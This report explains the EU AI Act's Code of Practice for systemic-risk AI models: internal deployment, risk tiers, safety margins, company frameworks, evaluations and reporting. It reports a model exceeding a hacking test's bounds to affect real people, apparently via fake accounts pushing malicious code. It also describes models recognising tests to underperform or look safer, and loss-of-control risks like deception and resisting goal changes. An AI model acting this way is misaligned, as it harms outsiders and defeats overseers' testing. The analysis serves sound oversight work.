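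A developer outside the EU can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If a European start-up then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the start-up becomes the model's provider and may have to meet the duties in Article 55, even though it did not train the model.

### Models used only inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" and asks whether the AI Act covers such models.

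It is easier to say whether the code covers a model used inside a company if the company plans to release it than if it never intends to. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Once a company plans to put a model on the EU market, some duties also apply to the model's development. LexisNexis notes that the Commission recognises this, although the Act excludes research and development before release from its scope.

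Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and sets out arguments on both sides. The argument for coverage starts with the Act's rules on AI systems. A company "puts into service" a system when it supplies it for first use, including for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, putting a system into service has the same effect as selling a product built on the model, so the model counts as placed on the market. An in-house coding assistant for staff in Paris could therefore bring its underlying model within the Act.

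The recital's exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models, which suggests that the Act can apply to internal use. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include internal use that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU.

The case against rests on the Act's articles. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, points out that the Act's main provision on scope refers to "putting into service" only for systems, and for models mentions only placing on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also reads the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market.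 Recitals can help to interpret the articles but cannot add duties to them.

Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal deployment unless a company develops and uses the model solely for scientific research and development. On this reading, the exclusion for work before release applies only until the model is first deployed, whether internally or externally.

The narrow reading is much stronger for a model that supports no product and that nobody uses in the EU than for one that a commercial service depends on, because the Commission has already said how it would treat the second case. Models that help to build their successors fall between the two. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and that companies are likely to use their internal models for this. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether such work is "essential"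 to the product that eventually comes out of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability as the reason for the limited release, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

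Under the Act, the first supply of a model to a single customer in the EU is enough to place it on the market, even if the model is not on general sale. The Commission's examples include access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure.

The model's status therefore depends on who received it and on what terms. If Anthropic, as part of its business, gave access to an organisation in the EU, it placed the model on the EU market. The same holds if a recipient elsewhere built the model into a service offered in the EU, unless Anthropic had clearly excluded that market, in which case the company offering the service would be the provider. If every recipient used the model outside the EU and none built it into anything offered in the EU, coverage would be as uncertain as it is for an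 internal model.

Anthropic could not avoid classification by arguing that it had restricted access for safety. The Commission does not accept safety mitigations as a reason to leave a model out of the class, and the Code lists access for vetted users as an example of such a mitigation. The restriction would help Anthropic when it had to show that it had dealt with the risk.

### Models no riskier than an earlier one

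Some models in the class, such as a cheaper version of an existing product, add little risk to what is already on the market. Appendix 2 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a lighter regime for these models. A signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for the lighter regime on cyberattacks, for instance, but not on biological weapons.

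A model can serve as a reference only if it meets three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and have its Model Report with the AI Office. Second, the signatory must know the model well enough. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, but for another company's model the signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

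The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
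3. No known difference between the models, for instance in design, tools or safeguards, would foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The signatory must leave a safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model and for errors in measurement.

If the new model qualifies, the signatory does not have to have independent external evaluators test it for that risk, or give such evaluators free access after release. If it qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The signatory need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model, and if all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its Framework either. It must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison, and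 it must still report serious incidents.

Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's risk assessment. This leniency does little for a new flagship, which will normally score higher than those older models, so the rule mainly helps smaller and cheaper versions. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, which seems to prevent a company from raising the risk in small steps by comparing each new model with the last.

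If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find a suitable replacement or carry out all the work it had skipped. The new model could stay on the market during that time, but the delay applies only to the skipped work. If the signatory finds that the new model's own risks are no longer acceptable, it must act on them before it continues to offer the model.

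## How a provider must decide whether a model's risk is acceptable

A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to identify and analyse the systemic risks of each systemic-risk model, and to decide whether they are acceptable, before putting the model on the EU market. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Commitments 1 to 5 set out these steps but set no numerical limit on risk, so each provider has to propose and justify its own limits.

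### Writing the Framework

Under Commitment 1, the provider writes down its method in advance. Besides a general description of that method, its Framework must include:

- the criteria by which the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons for them;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest level any of its models has reached;
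- the points at which it will run quick extra tests, for instance after a set amount of training compute;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for each process, and how the provider updates the Framework.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers may use joint forecasts. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. METR explains that such forecasts are meant to ensure safeguards are ready in time.

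The provider must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approving it. The provider then reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something like a serious incident casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the methods are still adequate and whether the provider has followed them. A provider may change its criteria, but each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

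### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 requires every provider to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, call these the "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents of these kinds, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon.
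- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

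The provider must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the types of harm in the Act's definition of the term. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider also considers past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

The provider then works out which of these risks meet every part of that definition. Other features support a finding of systemic risk but aren't essential, such as harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, is hard to reverse, or can be inflicted on many people by a few. The provider also considers how the risk could arise from what the model can do, what it tends to do, and circumstances such as its number of users or its access to tools.

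### Scenarios and estimates

Under the Code, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm from each risk it has identified could come about. The provider chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. In one of METR's sample scenarios, an AI system discovers several powerful ways to break into well-defended computers, and someone builds them into a worm that spreads through critical systems on its own. In another, a person with basic knowledge of biology develops a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step help from the model.

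Commitment 3 covers the analysis. Under Measure 3.1, the provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, from sources such as research papers, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of competing models. It can also survey people the model may affect. The provider then evaluates the model to find out what it can do.

Measure 3.3 requires the provider to model each risk by tracing the pathways from the AI model to the harm. For a cyberattack, the steps in a pathway might be finding a vulnerability, writing the attack code, breaking in, avoiding detection and doing damage. The provider can then ask which of these steps the model makes easier and what would still stop an attacker.

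Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code accepts many formats, including a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or just a single label such as "moderate". A label is hard to check afterwards, and two companies can mean different things by it. But there is little data on harms that have rarely or never happened, so a precise percentage could suggest more knowledge than the provider has.

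### Tiers, criteria and safety margins

The Code defines an acceptance criterion as any criterion in the Framework that the provider uses to decide whether its models' systemic risks are acceptable. One kind is a risk tier, which corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must define each tier by what a model can do. It may add other elements to the definition, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.

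Tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the top tier for biological weapons, the provider must therefore define a higher one. For risks other than the four specified ones, the provider may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

When a model reaches a tier, the provider needs the safeguards its Framework assigns to that tier, but the risk is not automatically unacceptable. The provider must explain how it uses its tiers to reach a decision and why this ensures that each risk is acceptable.

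The provider must do the same for the model's overall systemic risk, because risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. METR notes that the Code prescribes no method for this. One of the examples METR collected is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The provider must also include a safety margin, an allowance for what it may have got wrong or what may change. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

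1. The sources of the risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be inaccurate, for instance because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
3. The safeguards may fail, for instance because users find ways around them.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company tests its models on a fixed set of hacking tasks. Under its Framework, a model that solves at least 50% of them reaches a cyber tier and needs strict safeguards before release. The company's new model solves 38%.

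The company allows 10 percentage points for weak testing, because better testers might get more out of the model. It allows another 5 points for tools that may appear later and make the model more effective. The total is 38 + 10 + 5 = 53%. The company must therefore treat the model as having reached the tier and put safeguards in place before proceeding.

A different margin reverses the decision:

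| | Larger margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% | 38% |
| Allowance for weak testing | 10 points | 5 points |
| Allowance for later tools | 5 points | 5 points |
| Total | 53% | 48% |
| Tier that begins at 50% | Reached | Not reached |

The model is the same in both columns. The smallest margin that brings it into the tier is 12 points.

Whether the smaller margin is fair depends on the evidence. If the testers spent another month with better tools and the score stayed at 38%, a 5-point allowance for weak testing may be enough. If outside researchers scored 9 points higher with the company's previous model than its own testers had, 5 points would be hard to defend. The Code directs providers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

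Safeguards do not change the 53%, because the model still has the ability. The company has to show that attackers cannot use that ability, and it needs a margin here as well. Suppose its Framework allows up to 3% of serious attempts to get around the safeguards to succeed, and tests find that 2% do. If the company adds 2 percentage points for attack methods nobody has invented yet, the total is 4%, which is over the limit, so it must improve the safeguards or release the model to fewer people.

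### Safeguards and the decision to proceed

Commitment 5 requires safety measures that are robust enough for the way the provider releases the model. The Code's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and expanding access in stages. The provider can choose other measures. Commitment 6 adds security measures against theft and unauthorised access.

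Under Measure 4.2, the central rule, a provider may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the provider must first reduce them to an acceptable level and make sure they will stay there. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

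Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the provider's own use, so a company that judges a model too dangerous for customers cannot keep using it internally as before.

The ban on further development is harder to apply literally, because many safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests, are themselves development. According to the chapter's recitals, signatories should interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On that reading, a company could continue work that makes the model safer but not work that makes it more capable.

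Neither Measure 4.1 nor Measure 4.2 mentions a model's benefits. A provider could still include them in its criteria, for example by accepting more cyber risk from a model that helps defenders fix software. It would have to justify that choice like any other.

### Company frameworks in 2026

Leading developers had frameworks of this kind before the Code existed, and they revise them often. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared Measure 4.1 with documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By July 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replaced their documents, and OpenAI had published an additional document for legal purposes.

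OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarises the company's Framework under the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond it. The table shows which of the four specified risks each text has levels for.

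| Document | Risks with defined levels | Specified risks without them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | None, if the levels for AI research and misalignment cover loss of control |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyber offence, harmful manipulation, radiological and nuclear weapons |
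| METR's example, November 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Harmful manipulation (left blank for the developer) |

OpenAI has three tiers for each risk it covers. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers no more than public sources do, or gives some technical help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

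These tiers describe capabilities, as the Code requires, but the public text gives no test score at which any of them begins. In METR's more exact sample, the first cyber tier begins when a model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the second begins at 40 hours. METR warns that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm, so a tier with an exact threshold can still begin at the wrong level.

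OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It promises appropriate safety margins but gives no figures. But it treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and in some cases, instead of waiting for proof of danger, it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This may be true of influence campaigns, which become visible only when someone runs one. The full Framework that goes to the AI Office may include tiers for manipulation, but if it does not, it falls short of the Code.

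Google DeepMind's main levels are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each one it sets an "alert threshold" as a safety margin, meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The invented company could do the same by acting at 35%, which is 50% minus its margin of 15 points.

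When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It does not define that level, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. Measure 4.2 covers all three, so a provider that relied on this rule would need to show in some other way that the risk from internal use was acceptable, for example by pointing to tight control over access.

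For most of its thresholds, Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed them. When a model does cross one, Anthropic wants the developer to make "a strong argument" that the model will not cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has a separate document with tiers for legal duties. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes that document as covering the California law "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control among the risks covered, but does not list harmful manipulation.

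### When rivals take less care

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause still drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's document for the EU has no such clause, although OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

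Google DeepMind considers what rivals have released when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises people had relied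 on in making important decisions.

The new policy requires both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to delay highly capable models where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have shown they have strong safeguards.

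The Code does not excuse a provider because of what its rivals do. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must decide whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. A provider could argue that this means only the risk the model adds, which is small if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The Code gives this argument some support, since it suggests studying what other models on the market can do and exempts a model from the security Commitment if a more capable one is free to download.

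But every developer can make the same argument. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite it to justify releasing another, and a third can cite both. The total risk grows even though each release seems to add little. The Code's rules on safe reference models guard against this. A provider that wanted to compare its model with a rival's poorly safeguarded one would have to explain why Measure 4.1 allows a comparison that those rules exclude.

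A fixed baseline also limits the problem. For known chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. For new types of weapon, Anthropic's comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 moves neither threshold, though it can still affect what a company decides to do once its model crosses one.

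### Who decides what is acceptable

The main criticism of this system is that companies judge their own products. The provider chooses the tiers, most of the tests and the size of the margin, and it loses money if it delays a release. Two providers with identical models could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions. Outside evaluators may test the model, but the provider makes the decision, and the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a tier before a provider relies on it.

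Providers can also move their limits. Anthropic changed how it defines its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and it revised a weapons threshold in May. Under the July text, a model does not cross the research threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August 2025, METR's sample tier for AI research began at projects that take an expert eight hours, and three months later it began at 40 hours. Such changes may be honest corrections, but a company whose model is close to a limit could also make them to avoid a delay.

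Defenders of the Code can reply that companies know their models best and that no public body has a better measure. A legal limit set at a score of 50% on one set of hacking tasks would be easy to enforce, but it could miss a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

The Code limits providers' freedom to decide what risk is acceptable. A provider must give the AI Office its reasons and the details of its safety margins. Its Framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If one company shows that a stricter risk tier is workable, others will find it harder to defend a looser one. This pressure is limited because the Code defines best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models themselves accept as best.

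The lack of a better measure is a good reason not to put a number in the law, but a weaker reason to let companies make the final decision, because a regulator could ask them to propose limits and still require its approval before release. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties determine which safety arguments are adequate, because developers may disagree about what good risk assessment is. A duty to give reasons restrains a company only if someone with enough expertise reads those reasons and can reject them.

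### Risks that are not on the list

The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but the code's list of specified risks covers them only in part, through harmful manipulation. A provider must still consider risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but if it concludes that they are not systemic, it does not have to write scenarios for them, estimate them or set criteria for accepting them.

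In April 2025, before the Code was finished, Fortune reported criticism that the EU was making mandatory tests for disinformation and harm to democracy optional for companies. The final Code meets part of this complaint. Its list of risks includes manipulation that could undermine democratic processes, but not discrimination, privacy or illegal content.

The case for leaving them off is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. Other EU rules also deal with many of these harms, including the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as CV sorting.

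The argument for including them is that a bias that matters little in one product could affect millions of people if it is in a model that thousands of companies use. More capable models may also make more decisions about people with less human supervision. Samwald and colleagues partly recognise both points by listing discriminatory bias, the number of users and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk.

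The word "specific" excludes most risks to fundamental rights if it means that only the most advanced models pose the risk, but leaves many of them in if it covers any risk that grows with a model's capabilities. The Code's structure favours the narrower reading, because it makes specificity essential and treats growth with capabilities only as a contributing feature. But under the recitals, providers in doubt should interpret these criteria in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is.

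The company documents suggest that the wider search for risks has so far added little. None of the three has levels for discrimination or privacy. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and biased decisions spread over millions of people would meet neither. Google DeepMind leaves risks outside its framework to its other responsibility practices. Providers must describe in the Model Report how they searched for further risks, so the AI Office can ask why they dropped a particular risk.

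## How a provider shows that it complies

A provider that decides a model's risks are acceptable must be able to show the AI Office why. The Commission can test models itself during an investigation, but it normally relies on evidence the provider has collected. The Safety and Security chapter requires test results, the findings of outside evaluators, and a written case for each model, called the Model Report.

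### Tests that others could repeat

Measure 3.2 requires the provider to evaluate the model for each systemic risk the provider has identified, using methods of its choice. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities and behaviour nobody thought to look for.

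Appendix 3 requires these tests to have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test, and external validity, meaning that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does elsewhere. They must also be reproducible, so that other researchers who use the same data, methods and conditions get consistent results. The quick tests that a provider runs between full assessments need not meet these standards.

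Sample size is one part of internal validity. In the previous section, the invented company's model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks. If the set is a random sample of 100 such tasks, the standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 28% to 48%, and its upper end is close to the company's tier at 50%. With 400 tasks, the interval runs from about 33% to 43%. A provider can also support internal validity by keeping the test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, and reading what the model did as well as its score.

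External validity is harder to show. A model that solves hacking puzzles may fail against a real network with people defending it, or may do better because real networks have careless users. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real world. To show that results are reproducible, a provider can have an independent team repeat the test, or give the AI Office the data and code through a secure channel.

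### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model often scores much higher with better instructions, more tools or more computing power for each answer. Bringing out this extra ability is called elicitation. If testers do too little of it, they underestimate the risk.

The Code sets two minimum requirements for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the provider's own risk scenarios, and they must test the model with the same kinds of tools and software that users are likely to combine with it. If a scenario involves a criminal group that spends weeks building software around the model, a tester who types questions into a chat window does not meet the standard. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

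The provider must test the safeguards too, including against people trying to defeat them. The more its decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which its members can show by having a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test or having worked in the field for three years. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find software bugs that lower the model's score.

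Even skilled testers may not find a model's limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic. A provider in this position knows only the minimum its model can do, so its safety margin has to allow for abilities beyond those the tests showed.

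### When a model can recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or behave better than usual on tests of conduct, and so appear weaker or safer than it is. The Code requires providers to minimise the risk of such deception in their evaluations, and lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk.

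It can be difficult to tell whether this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If they behaved better only because they recognised the test, there is little reason to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use.

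Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Good results on tests of conduct are therefore weaker evidence of safety when a model may have recognised the tests. The tests are still useful, because a model that behaves badly even when it recognises a test is clearly a concern.

Monitoring after release, which Measure 3.5 requires, can help because it covers ordinary use. Providers can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, watch public forums for signs of misuse, or analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider that builds its own model into a product must monitor the model there too. Monitoring is harder when people download a model and run it themselves, because the provider does not see how they use it.

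### Outside evaluators

Before release, the provider must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. One of the Code's two exceptions is for a model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer, with regard to that risk.

The other exception applies if the provider looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days, for example, is a sufficient search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why it used no outside evaluator. A provider could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. To detect this, the AI Office would need to check the terms of the offer as well as whether anyone accepted it.

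Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same rules as the provider's own team. Depending on the risk, their access can extend to the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

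After release, a provider must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the model's chains of thought where available. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants. This access lets researchers look for problems that the first testers missed.

To count as "independent external", an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. The definition does not explicitly ban payment. A contract that supplies most of an evaluator's income probably makes it dependent, but a small fee from one client among many probably does not. An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the provider's goodwill for access to the next model.

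The Code protects evaluators who get access to a model after its release. The provider may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication beyond 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings only in exceptional cases. The provider may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

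Evaluators who test a model before release have less explicit protection. The provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, and it must include their available reports in the Model Report while leaving them in control of publication. But the 30-day limit and the ban on retaliation appear only in the Measure on post-release monitoring, so these evaluators need a contract that gives them the right to publish.

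In practice, the terms can be less generous than the Code's examples. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. METR worked without pay and had access to the model for 10 business days, half the period the Code gives as an example. Much of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

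This would not necessarily fall short of the Code. The 20 days are an example rather than a minimum, and METR used its own tests only to supplement other evidence. A right to edit is more worrying, because an evaluator must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. METR's approval of the final text is a safeguard, but readers cannot tell what an evaluator gave up to reach agreement.

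### The Model Report

Commitment 7 brings this evidence together in one document for the AI Office. The Model Report must include:

- a description of the model, how the provider trained it, how people are expected to use it and what principles it should follow;
- a detailed justification for accepting its systemic risks, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
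- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an account of how the provider ran and scored the tests;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- the available reports of outside evaluators, and the access and resources they received;
- the safeguards and their known limitations;
- an outline of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months.

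The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials check, for example, whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from a software fault.

Five random samples will usually reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rarer one. If a fault affects half of all runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five contains it. If it affects 10% of runs, the chance falls to about 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and reaching 95% would take 29 samples. In the British exercise, nine of 43 runs went wrong, and five runs chosen at random would have missed all nine about 29% of the time.

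Two other rules partly make up for this. A provider must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random sample misses it. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

The provider must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the provider's reasons for going ahead and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, for example, the full report could arrive as late as Monday 22 March.

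The AI Office receives the report but does not approve the model, so a provider can release it without waiting for an answer. The EU's rules for medicines, by contrast, require a company to get authorisation before it can sell. The Code's arrangement avoids delaying every release for a review, but people may already be using a model by the time the Office reads the report and finds that the justification is poor.

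The provider must also keep the report current. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. An update is due sooner if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better method of testing. If the provider's own change to the model undermines that case, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change.

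METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and its safeguards may protect several models. The Code centres on the release of each model, but the six-monthly updates and the annual review of the Framework bring it somewhat closer to METR's approach. Providers may also cover several models in one Model Report if they cannot explain the risks of one without the others.

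Besides the report, Measure 10.1 requires detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how it fits into products. The provider must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and show them to the AI Office on request. It must also be able to show how it made its key decisions and why it chose its methods.

### What the public sees

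The public gets much less than the AI Office.

| Material | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of approval | Summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Model Report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later | Summary, on the same condition |
| Samples from evaluations | At least five per relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing required |
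| Detailed technical records | On request | Nothing required |
| Outside evaluators' reports | In the Model Report, where available and subject to confidentiality | Whatever the evaluators can publish |

Under Measure 7.7, a provider may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only if national security laws require this. In the public summary, the provider can also leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would make its safeguards easier to defeat. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level.

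Measure 10.2 requires publication only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outside researchers and other developers can help find errors in a risk assessment, but only if they know what the provider did. A provider could argue that it is enough to report to the AI Office and publish nothing, but this would be hard to defend for a leading model with new abilities.

### The words on which proof turns

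Much of the chapter depends on the terms "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art". Its glossary defines all three, but none of the definitions includes a measurable threshold.

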